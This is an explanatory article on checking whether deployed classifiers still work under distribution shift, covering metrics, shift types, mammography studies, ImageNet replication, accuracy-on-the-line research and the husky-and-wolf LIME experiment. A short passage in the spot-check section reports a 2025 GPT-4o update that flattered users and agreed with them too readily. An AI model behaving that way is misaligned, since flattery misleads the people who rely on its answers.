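# How to tell whether a deployed classifier still works on new kinds of input

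## What it means for a deployed classifier to work

A classifier is a computer model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, usually with a score for each category. Spam filters are classifiers, and so are programs that sort X-rays into normal and suspicious. Developers train a classifier on examples whose correct categories they know, test it on more examples of the same kind, and then deploy it, which means using it on inputs whose correct categories nobody has supplied. Some of those inputs will be unlike anything in the training data, and accuracy can then drop sharply even though the software still runs normally.

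Suppose Hospital A builds a classifier that sorts mammograms (breast X-rays) into "cancer" and "no cancer". Each scan is an input, and its label is the correct category, established by a biopsy or later follow-up. The distribution at Hospital A is how often each kind of scan occurs there with each label. It depends on the patients, such as how many have dense breasts or small tumours, and on the hospital's machines. The engineers train the classifier on most of their labelled scans and keep 1,000 back for a held-out test. Later, Hospital B buys the software. Its patients are older and its machines come from another maker, so its distribution differs from that of the training data. This difference is a distribution shift. A scan of a kind that was absent or very rare in training, perhaps one showing a breast implant, is an out-of-distribution input.

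### Five measures from one table

The classifier scores each scan from 0 to 1 for cancer and flags it if the score reaches a threshold, here 0.5. The results below for the 1,000 held-out scans are invented and use only three scores to keep the arithmetic short.

| Score for cancer | Scans | Cancer | No cancer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 90 | 72 | 18 | flagged |
| 0.10 | 210 | 21 | 189 | cleared |
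| 0.01 | 700 | 7 | 693 | cleared |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | |

Accuracy is the share of results that are correct. The classifier flagged 72 cancers and cleared 882 healthy scans, so it was right on 954 of 1,000 scans, or 95.4%. The false negative rate is the share of true cases that the classifier misses, here 28 of 100, or 28%. Medical papers usually give its complement, sensitivity (72% here), together with specificity, the share of healthy scans cleared (98%). The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 72 of 90, or 80%.

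Accuracy makes a classifier look best but is the least useful of these figures to a hospital, because a program that cleared every scan would reach 90%. With a rarer disease, that program would score even higher. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested a Google classifier on mammograms from 115,973 British women, of whom 2,001 had cancer. A program that cleared all of them would have been 98% accurate.

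AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs and gives an AUC of 0.92. Because AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, it is useful for comparing models but risky for checking a deployed classifier, which does use one. Kelly's team also ran the Google classifier live at 12 London sites in 2023 and 2024, without letting it influence care, using thresholds they had set on data from years earlier. AUC was 0.98 on both the old and new data, but the classifier flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. After about two weeks, the team had to change the threshold.

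Calibration, the last of the five, is the match between confidence and accuracy. Confidence is the score a classifier gives its chosen category, so it is 0.80 for the flagged scans and 0.90 or 0.99 for the cleared ones. Cancer is present in 80% of the flagged scans, while 90% of the scans cleared at 0.90 and 99% of those cleared at 0.99 are healthy. The classifier is therefore perfectly calibrated, even though it misses more than a quarter of the cancers.

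### What the held-out test guarantees

Write P for the distribution at Hospital A, X for a scan, Y for its label and f for the classifier. Let the loss be 1 when f(X) differs from Y and 0 when they agree. The expected error, or risk, is the average loss over the whole distribution:

R(P) = E[loss(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P.

We can't compute R(P) because we don't have every scan that Hospital A might ever take. Instead, we estimate it with the average loss on the n labelled scans in the held-out test, which here is 46/1,000 = 4.6%.

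If those scans are independent draws from P, and the engineers didn't use them to build the classifier, the estimate will probably be close to the true value. For n = 1,000, Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any P, puts the two within 4.3 percentage points of each other with 95% probability. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) note in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that this bound can be quite loose when individual losses vary little. The usual normal approximation gives about 1.3 points here. The guarantee is therefore that accuracy on further scans drawn from P will be about 95.4%, within sampling error. The calculation doesn't involve Hospital B's distribution, Q, so a larger test set reduces the uncertainty about R(P) but not about R(Q). Sun and Lampert (2019) point out in *KS(conf)* that a system with perfect accuracy under the expected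 conditions may perform at chance level or worse outside them.

In *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers*, Hickman, Gomes and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify dense breasts using only images from Hologic machines. Its AUC was 0.98 on held-out Hologic images, 0.90 on Siemens images, and 0.56 on General Electric images, which is barely better than guessing. Chance variation in training cannot explain the gap, because the team trained five more models on separate sets of Hologic images and all five scored between 0.974 and 0.982 on the Hologic test. The held-out result was highly repeatable, but it did not predict how the classifier would perform on General Electric images. Most drops are smaller. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a systematic review of 86 radiology algorithms in which 81%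 did worse on outside data and nearly a quarter lost 0.1 or more of AUC.

A classifier can score well on a held-out test by relying on a feature that later causes errors in deployment. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, imagine a prostate-cancer model trained on sharp images from a powerful MRI scanner, mostly of younger men, and then used in clinics with weaker scanners and older patients. The model may learn to use image quality to predict cancer. Image quality would then be a shortcut, which is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. The held-out images come from the same source as the training images, so the shortcut works on them too.

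### Three kinds of shift

Researchers sort shifts by which part of the distribution changes. P(X) is how often each kind of scan appears, and P(Y) is how often each label appears. P(Y|X) is the chance of each label for a given scan, and P(X|Y) is how often each kind of scan appears among scans of cancers or among scans of healthy breasts.

In **covariate shift**, the inputs change but the right answers for them don't, so Q(X) ≠ P(X) while Q(Y|X) = P(Y|X). Accuracy can rise or fall, depending on the new mix of inputs. Suppose 20% of women at Hospital A have dense breasts, and the classifier errs on 15% of their scans and 2% of the others. Its overall error is then 4.6%, as in the table. If 60% of the women at Hospital B have dense breasts, and the scans within each group look the same as before, error rises to 9.8%. If only 10% do, error falls to 3.3%.

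**Label shift** means that the category frequencies change while each category looks the same: Q(Y) ≠ P(Y), with Q(X|Y) = P(X|Y). Suppose Hospital B takes 10,000 scans, of which 2% show cancer instead of 10%. The classifier still finds 72% of cancers (144 of 200) and still clears 98% of healthy scans (9,604 of 9,800). Accuracy rises to 97.5%, and AUC stays the same. The positive predictive value drops from 80% to 42%, because the 196 false alarms now outnumber the 144 true ones. Calibration also fails, since a score of 0.80 now means a 42% chance of cancer. Real changes in frequency can be far larger. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports test sets with 36 malignant cases out of 78 at Duke University, 27 out of 103 at Emory University and 447 out of 449 in a set from the company iCAD.

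**Concept shift** is a change in the right answer for the same input, so that Q(Y|X) ≠ P(Y|X). Suppose 50 of the 1,000 scans show a borderline growth that Hospital A's pathologists call benign and Hospital B's call cancer, and the classifier clears 45 of them and flags 5. It makes 5 errors on these scans at Hospital A. At Hospital B, it makes 45 errors on identical scans with the same scores, and overall accuracy falls from 95.4% to 91.4%. Concept shift doesn't always lower accuracy, which would have risen here if the classifier had flagged most of the 50. But when a classifier is mostly right, a change in the right answers has more chances to create errors than to remove them. If the mix of scans stays the same, no check that uses only scans and scores can detect the change, because neither has changed.

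In practice, the three kinds of shift occur together. At one American hospital, according to *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Covid changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% while true cases declined, and the hospital had to retire the alert algorithm. The weaker link between fever and sepsis is concept shift, but the hospital's patients had also changed.

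*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) splits a drop in accuracy into three parts. Its example is a model that predicts whether a person has a job, with 70% accuracy in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. The method compares the two states through a shared population, made up of the kinds of people common in both. Moving from West Virginia's population to the shared one, while keeping West Virginia's labels, measures the effect of harder but familiar cases. Switching to Maryland's labels for the shared population measures concept shift. Moving from there to Maryland's full population measures the effect of people whom the training data hardly covered. The three changes in error add up to the whole drop. The first calls for reweighting the old data, the second for collecting new labels or finding better input features,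 and the third for surveying the missing groups.

The shared population is necessary because "the same input with a different answer" only makes sense for inputs that occur in both places. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is not well defined where old and new inputs do not overlap. If no image from Hospital B's machines resembles any image from Hospital A's, nobody can say how much of a drop in performance comes from changed answers.

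Podkopaev and Ramdas think that alarms should depend more on how much damage a shift does than on what kind of shift it is. They call a shift harmful if R(Q) > R(P) + ε, where ε is a tolerance that the user states in advance, and benign otherwise. In one of their benign examples, the inputs of two categories cluster around centres four standard deviations apart. The share of one category falls from 70% to 30%, but a classifier that draws its line halfway between the centres is still right about 97.7% of the time. Whether a shift counts as harmful also depends on what the user chooses to measure. Hospital B's drop in cancer frequency is benign if the user measures accuracy with a tolerance of two percentage points, but a radiologist would call it harmful because most alerts are now false.

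### Averages and subgroups

A subgroup is a set of inputs that share a trait, and accuracy on it can differ from the average. The classifier at Hospital A makes 46 errors per 1,000 scans, 30 of them on the 200 scans of dense breasts and 16 on the other 800. Suppose a change in image processing makes ordinary scans clearer and dense ones less clear, so that the classifier now makes 40 errors on dense breasts and 6 on the rest. Overall accuracy is still 95.4%, so anyone monitoring only that figure would miss that the error rate for women with dense breasts has risen from 15% to 20%.

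A classifier's average performance can hide large differences between kinds of input. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a commercial classifier on 22,673 past mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. The images came from three makes of machine, and the same threshold was used for all of them. Sensitivity was 83.8% overall, but it was 90.5% on both Siemens and General Electric machines and 65.7% on Philips machines. The Philips figure is based on only 35 cancers, with a 95% interval of 48% to 81%, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The difference in scores is more certain. The median score was 3 out of 100 on Philips images, compared with 10 and 8 on the other two makes. Lowering the threshold for Philips machines raised their sensitivity to 77.1%, still well below the others.

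### Why nothing looks wrong

The vendor had licensed that classifier for all three machines, and neither the programme nor its radiologists knew at first that the scores differed. No error message alerted them. An image classifier multiplies and adds pixel values using numbers fixed in training, then converts the results into scores, so it can process any image of the right format. As Sun and Lampert point out, the output is always one of the categories from training, even if the input belongs to none of them, and a wrong answer has the same form as a right one.

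A classifier can also score well on a familiar benchmark and do much worse on new kinds of input. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review of skin-lesion imaging, describes an algorithm whose balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the categories, so that rare ones count as much as common ones) fell from 82.0% on a familiar benchmark to 58.8% on a dataset closer to the variety seen in clinics. The algorithm had particular difficulty with diagnoses absent from its training data. The review warns that a system may give a confident answer to an unfamiliar image when it would be safer to defer to a doctor.

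A missed cancer may also surface only years later, because doctors do not biopsy women whose scans look clear. Kelly and colleagues followed women for 39 months to establish the labels for their study of past scans. They could not wait that long in the live trial, so they watched the share of women flagged instead. That share reveals a classifier that flags too many women, but when a classifier misses cancers, a low share may look like good performance. At the common threshold, the Swiss classifier flagged 5.0% of Philips mammograms and 23.5% of Siemens ones, and a busy clinic could easily welcome the lower rate as fewer false alarms. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the American regulator had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

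### Changed inputs, lower accuracy, wrong predictions

Someone checking a deployed classifier may want to know whether the inputs have changed, whether accuracy has fallen, or whether one particular prediction is wrong. People often mistake the answer to one of these questions for the answer to another.

Checking whether the inputs have changed means comparing P(X) with Q(X), which doesn't require labels. A two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data could have come from the same distribution, can compare last year's scans with this week's. The distribution can shift even when every input is familiar. Sun and Lampert give the example of a supermarket where customers suddenly buy only the cheap products.

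Whether accuracy has fallen depends on R(P) and R(Q), and measuring this directly requires labels from the new setting. A label-free accuracy estimate relies instead on assumptions about how the shift works, because a pure concept shift cannot be detected from unlabelled data. Dolin and colleagues set up two separate statistical tests, one for any difference between the old and new data and one for a drop in performance beyond a stated tolerance. The two tests can give different results. In experiments with a model for pathology images, *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) found that shifts in the inputs did not always lower performance.

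A prediction can be wrong even without any shift in the inputs. Hospital A's classifier makes 46 errors per 1,000 scans on the hospital's own scans. A person can spot-check a few predictions and tell whether they are wrong, if that person can recognise the correct answer. Automatic checks tend to use low confidence as a warning sign, and many out-of-distribution detectors use the same signal to flag unfamiliar inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that such detectors confuse an uncertain prediction with an unfamiliar input. A blurry but ordinary scan from Hospital A can get a score near 0.5, and a scan from a machine not represented in the training data can get 0.99.

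## A new test set for ImageNet: how far held-out accuracy carries over

One way to test how far held-out accuracy carries over is to collect new inputs by repeating the steps that produced the old ones, and test the same classifiers on them. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* for two of the most widely used test sets in image recognition. CIFAR-10 has tiny pictures in ten categories, such as birds and trucks, while ImageNet has much larger pictures in 1,000 categories. Researchers had competed for the best score on both for almost ten years. The team tried to change as little as possible, so the experiment is close to a best case. The shift is usually larger when a classifier is used at a new hospital.

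### Repeating the collection

For CIFAR-10, the team drew new images from Tiny Images, the larger collection that the original images came from, and matched the original mix of search keywords within each category. Two graduate students on the team took the role of the paid students who had labelled the first version. The new test set has 2,000 images.

For ImageNet, the researchers took pictures from the photo site Flickr, uploaded in about the same years as the originals. Like ImageNet's makers, they hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker saw a grid of 48 candidates and selected those that showed a given category, such as goldfish. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The grids also contained some original ImageNet pictures, so the researchers could measure their selection frequencies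 too. They then picked ten new images per category, 10,000 in all, to match the selection frequencies of the originals.

Every classifier did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by about 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best classifier went from 82.9% to 72.2%. When an answer counted as right if the correct category was among the classifier's top five, the best ImageNet result fell from 96% to 90%, a drop equal to roughly five years of progress in the field. However, the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed.

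### Three gaps

Write E_old for a classifier's error on the old test images and E_new for its error on the new ones. As before, R(P) and R(Q) are its expected errors on the old and new distributions. Then

E_new − E_old = [R(P) − E_old] + [R(Q) − R(P)] + [E_new − R(Q)].

The adaptivity gap, R(P) − E_old, is the amount by which the old test flatters the classifier because developers have tuned their models on it. The distribution gap, R(Q) − R(P), is the effect of a real difference between old and new images. The sampling gap, E_new − R(Q), comes from the luck of the draw in picking the new images. (Recht and colleagues call it the generalization gap.)

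Sampling error is far too small to explain the results. With 10,000 images, the 95% interval around a measured accuracy extends at most about 1 point each way, and even a 99.99% interval extends only about 2. The new CIFAR-10 test set is smaller, but the best classifier scored 95.5% on it, with an interval of 94.5% to 96.4%, well below the 98.4% it scored on the old test set.

The study found no sign that overuse of the old test set, the more popular explanation for the drop in accuracy, had grown over time. When developers try hundreds of settings and keep whichever scores best on the same images, some of the improvement is specific to those images. Later classifiers are the product of more such tuning, so growing overuse would make their gains smaller on new images. But between AlexNet, from 2012, and the best classifier in the study, accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the old ImageNet images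 and by 28.2 points on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concede that this doesn't rule out every kind of overuse, since tuning might have inflated all the classifiers' scores on the old images by about the same amount. Because they had also ruled out sampling, the distribution gap became their leading explanation.

### A straight line between old and new accuracy

When the team plotted new accuracy against old, the classifiers fell close to a straight line. In percentages, the fitted lines are:

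- CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × old − 72.7
- ImageNet: new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

The network Wide ResNet-28-10 scored 95.9% on the old CIFAR-10 test set. For the new test set, the line gives 1.69 × 95.9 − 72.7 = 89.4%, and the network scored 89.7%. ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on the old ImageNet test set. For the new one, the ImageNet line gives 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7%, and the network scored 67.0%.

These lines can't hold at every accuracy. On the CIFAR-10 line, a classifier with 43% accuracy on the old images would get zero on the new ones, although guessing among ten categories gets 10%. The fit improves if both accuracies are transformed with the probit function, Φ⁻¹, which converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The relation is then Φ⁻¹(new) = u × Φ⁻¹(old) + v, with constants u and v.

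How much sturdier the best CIFAR-10 classifier looks than the weakest depends on the scale used to measure the drops. In percentage points, the best lost 2.9 and the weakest one in the main results lost 12.5. In probit units, both lost 0.45, with the best falling from 2.144 to 1.695 and the weakest from 1.063 to 0.616.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model that would produce this pattern. Suppose that each image has a difficulty τ, normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that a classifier with skill s gets it right with probability Φ(s − τ). Averaged over the test set, its accuracy is

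Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, μ goes up and every classifier loses the same number of probit units. The paper presents this model as an illustration and doesn't claim that it is the true explanation. Still, the model weakens one of the paper's conclusions, that robustness improves with accuracy, because uniformly harder images would give the more accurate classifiers smaller drops in percentage points even if they coped with change no better than the others.

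### Harder images and noisy workers

The team built three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of candidate images to see how much the choice of images mattered. They removed wrongly labelled images by hand.

| How the team chose images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
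| Ten most often selected per category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Choosing the easiest images therefore raised scores slightly above their old level. The 14-point spread is about as large as the range of accuracy on the old test set among the convolutional networks (the standard design for image recognition at the time) developed after AlexNet. On casual inspection, all three sets would look like pictures of the right things from Flickr. On CIFAR-10, people did about as well on the new images as on the old, even on those that were hardest for the classifiers.

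Workers had selected the matched set's images slightly more often than the originals (0.73 against 0.71), so those images should have been no harder to classify. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop in accuracy to noise in those selection frequencies. They compare the problem to matching a pile of rigged coins, which always land heads, with coins from a fair pile. If you flip every coin ten times, a few fair coins will also land heads every time. Their records match those of the rigged coins, but each will almost certainly land tails at least once in the next ten flips.

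Ten workers' votes give only a noisy estimate of how often workers in general would select an image. Most candidates from Flickr were mediocre, so one that eight of ten workers selected had probably received slightly more votes than its true selection frequency would predict. ImageNet's makers had already filtered their pictures for clarity, so an original with the same eight votes had more likely received fewer than predicted. Pairing the two therefore puts a harder image in the new set. In a simplified model that Engstrom and colleagues use for illustration, selection with n workers produces a mixture in which a share n/(n + α + β) has the intended selection frequencies and the rest resembles the unfiltered pool, which α and β describe. With α = β = 2, ten workers give 71% intended and 29% unfiltered, while forty workers would give 91% and 9%.

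The team then showed the images to 40 new workers each. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new images were harder. Cutting the number of workers in the 2019 data from ten to five also widened the accuracy drop from 12 points to 14, as expected under this explanation. Reweighting the new images by the better measurements reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. A standard correction for the remaining noise brought it to 4.6, and a fuller statistical model brought it to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. By that estimate, selection explains 8.1 of the 11.7 points. The rest could come from some other shift or from overuse of the old test.

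This correction makes ImageNet classifiers look less fragile under faithful replication, but it offers little reassurance to anyone who deploys one. Nobody removes the unclear pictures from a deployed classifier's inputs, and a modest change in clarity lowered accuracy by about eight points. That change was too small for the original team to notice with ten workers per image.

### The hopeful reading

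If new accuracy follows old accuracy along a line, as it did in the 2019 results, then improving the held-out score should also improve performance elsewhere, and the best classifier on the old test should be the best one to deploy. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Accuracy on the Line* with more than 3,000 trained models. The table gives some of their results. R² is the share of the variation in new accuracy that the line accounts for, on the probit scale.

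| Old data | New data | Classifiers | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | another rebuilt test set, CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | same categories, images from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | the rebuilt test set of 2019 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | cameras in new places, models pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
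| Wildlife cameras | cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, older methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as modern networks. Changing a model's size, training it for longer or giving it more data from the old source moved it along the line but not off it. More of the same data therefore raised accuracy on both test sets but did not change the relationship between the two.

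Why should there be a line at all? Miller and colleagues prove that one appears in a simple setting. Inputs of two categories form round clouds in d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, with spread σ. The shift multiplies the centres by α, moves them a distance β in a random direction and multiplies the spread by γ. For any linear classifier that doesn't depend on that direction, with probability at least 1 − δ,

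|Φ⁻¹(new) − (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old)| ≤ (β/γσ) × √(2 log(2/δ)/d).

The right-hand side shrinks as d grows, so with many dimensions the classifiers lie almost exactly on a line with slope α/γ. If α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 97.7% accuracy (2 probit units) falls to 1.4 units, or 91.9%. The proof assumes that the shift is independent of what the classifiers have learned, so the guarantee no longer holds if the shift affects the features they rely on.

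According to *Data Curation Matters* (2025), using the line to check a deployed classifier requires the classifier's old accuracy and the line's slope and intercept, and R² is the usual test of whether the line is good enough. But fitting the line takes labelled data from the new setting, unless agreement between models can stand in for labels, and anyone with such data can measure the classifier's accuracy directly. The relation is therefore more useful for choosing between classifiers than for finding out whether one still works.

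Miller and colleagues suggest that a linear relationship between old and new accuracy under one shift makes such a relationship likely under similar shifts. This inference also needs care, because scores on two new test sets may correlate only because some models are better in general. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) proposes a stricter comparison that removes the part of each new score that old accuracy predicts, then correlates what is left.

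### When the line breaks or turns downward

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. The clearest was Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from hospitals that stain and scan tissue differently, where a classifier has to detect whether a small patch contains tumour. Among models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals, accuracy at a new one ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the relationship between the original and new accuracy, with an R² of 0.44. When the noise had the same patterns of variation across pixels as the images, R² rose to 0.93.

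In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found cases in which classifiers with higher accuracy on the old data had lower accuracy on the new data. They took ten networks already trained on Camelyon17, which differed only in their random starting points, and retrained the last layer of each with ten random seeds for one to ten passes through the data, producing 1,000 classifiers. Within nearly every network, accuracy on the old hospitals and accuracy on the new one moved in opposite directions as training went on. The differences in accuracy on the old hospitals were small, so the team also trained sets of 24 classifiers under a rule that pushed them to use different features. These classifiers covered a wider range of accuracy and showed the downward trend clearly, in some cases after both accuracies had first risen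 together.

Earlier studies could easily have missed this. When Teney and colleagues kept only the classifiers with ten passes of training and plotted all ten networks together, the downward trends disappeared. The points formed a vertical band, with similar accuracy on the old data and widely varying accuracy on the new data. Likewise, anyone who keeps only the version of a classifier with the best held-out score will never find out whether a worse-scoring version would have done better in deployment.

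The team found inverse relations between accuracy on old and new data, to varying degrees, on four of five further datasets. They attribute these to shortcuts. They propose that the two accuracies rise together under mild shifts, while larger shifts produce either no pattern or an inverse relation. They call this ordering informal and say that the frequency of inverse relations is hard to estimate. Their results refute the idea that accuracy on old data is always a safe guide to accuracy on new data, but they don't show that inverse relations are the norm.

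### What recent work adds

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive the conditions under which a shift exposes a classifier's reliance on shortcuts. They show that when those conditions hold, accuracy on the shifted data no longer rises in line with held-out accuracy. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited do show that rising line, which suggests that these benchmarks lack the harmful shifts they were meant to test. The many such lines in the literature may therefore reflect the choice of test sets more than how classifiers behave in deployment.

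A positive correlation between old and new accuracy can also hide a negative one on most of the new images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 classifiers to detect abnormalities on chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Across classifiers, accuracy on the first four collections and on the fifth had a correlation of 0.86. The team then searched for the subset of new images with the lowest correlation. On one subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, it was −0.60, so the overall positive correlation came from the remaining 23%.

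A search for bad subsets will tend to find some, so the team chose the images using one group of classifiers and measured the correlation on another. The result held when the two groups had different architectures. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, while the most often misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal. The size of the effect varies a lot. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings and sketches, the largest clearly negative subset covered only 6% of the new images. Correlation also measures how consistently accuracy falls, so it can be strong even if the fall is small. In the published abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues claim only that the positive relation "can be" an artefact of pooling different images.

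*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) reports a similar weakness for subgroups. It studies changes in how labels are distributed across data sources, and scores classifiers by their accuracy on their worst subgroup. Over five runs with different random seeds, this score on old data had no strong correlation with the same score on new data, though five runs are too few to rule out a relation. Accuracy on new data did closely track the size of the shift, which a developer who has only the old score doesn't know.

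### Large pretrained models

For large models pretrained on huge collections, the line can depend on the pretraining data. Miller and colleagues (2021) found that models pretrained on ImageNet stayed on the usual line when trained further on CIFAR-10 or satellite images, but followed a different one on wildlife pictures. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) studied how language models' losses on different datasets relate to each other. It found that the pretraining data determines the trend, while model size, training settings and even large differences in architecture have little effect. Both studies suggest that a line fitted to models with one kind of pretraining data may not apply to models with another, although the second measured loss rather than accuracy.

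It is also often unclear which data are new to such a model. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, point out that datasets gathered from the web cover so many kinds of image that they may include the test domains. The same uncertainty applies to one of the more encouraging results in the chest X-ray study. Salaudeen's team also tested models that learn from images paired with text, without training them on any of the old data. These models showed positive correlations, from 0.62 to 1.00, on the subsets where ordinary classifiers had shown inverse relations. The team warns against taking this as robustness. The old and new images may both have been unfamiliar to the models, or both may have been in their training data. In either case, the comparison does not test how well accuracy carries over from familiar inputs to unfamiliar ones.

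In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen disputes the assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment. Teney and colleagues gave a reason to doubt this in 2022. If nearly all the cows in a source of pictures stand on grass, a larger sample from that source will contain an equally strong misleading association between cows and grass.

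## The husky and wolf experiment: what people conclude from looking at predictions

People often have no labelled data from the setting where they use a model, so they do a spot check, which means running a few inputs through the model and deciding from the results whether to trust it. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, surveyed 51 volunteers, most of them technical users of language models, and found that 82% had judged a model by trying it on their own prompts or tasks.

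### What a quick look can catch

A spot check takes minutes and works best on severe faults. If a programming error swapped the two categories in Hospital A's mammogram classifier, accuracy would fall from 95.4% to 4.6%, and someone who checked ten results would probably find nine or ten wrong. Blank images from a faulty scanner would be just as obvious to anyone who opened the files.

People can also notice a fault that nobody thought to measure. In 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later wrote that its offline evaluations had generally looked good, and that the few users who tried the new version in a comparison test seemed to like it. No deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off, although they were more concerned about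 its tone and style and did not name sycophancy.

Later that year, users of Anthropic's model Claude complained that its answers had got worse. The complaints led Anthropic's engineers to three separate infrastructure bugs, according to the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's admission that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Some symptoms were easy to see, such as the odd characters and broken code listed in The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced another month of complaints to three changes in its coding tool and related products.

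These successes came from large numbers of people using the models every day, who together tried far more inputs than one person would in a spot check. Even so, Anthropic could not at first tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and it took most of August 2025 to open an investigation. A classifier's output is also harder for a person to judge than a chatbot's written answer, because it is only a category.

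### Ten pictures of wolves and huskies

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, tested whether people can spot a subtler fault. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photos in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photos, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of what the animal looked like.

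The team showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct. In the other two, the classifier had called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The team asked the students whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. The students then saw the same pictures with explanations marking the parts of each image that had most influenced the prediction, and answered again. Three evaluators judged whether each student had mentioned snow or the background, and the team used the majority judgment.

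| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

More than a third of these trained students trusted a classifier that ignored the animal, and more than half failed to name the cue. The researchers had also made the flaw easier to notice by making sure that the ten pictures included two mistakes. A snow detector and a wolf detector give the same answers on the other eight pictures, so only the two mistakes could reveal the difference. Suppose that in ordinary use 90% of wolves and 10% of huskies appear in snow. The classifier would then be 90% accurate, and about 35% of random samples of ten pictures would contain no mistakes.

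The explanations came from LIME, the method that the paper introduced. LIME divides an image into segments, makes many copies with random segments hidden, and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a simple model to the scores. Write z for a copy, f(z) for the classifier's score on it, and z′ for a list of ones and zeros recording which segments are visible. LIME looks for a small set of weights w that minimises

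Σ π(z) × [f(z) − w·z′]²,

where π(z) gives more influence to copies that resemble the original. The segments with the largest weights form the explanation.

The result can depend on how LIME hides a segment. If it fills a patch of snow with its average colour, the off-white result still looks like snow, so the score may hardly change. *LIMEtree* (2020) found that explanations varied with the colour used, and therefore questions the importance of snow in the husky picture. This is more a problem for LIME than for the experiment, because Ribeiro's team had checked the snow rule on 60 photos.

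The students did much better after seeing explanations, but the experiment had no group that saw the pictures twice without explanations. Some students may have noticed the snow only because they looked at the pictures and answered the same question a second time.

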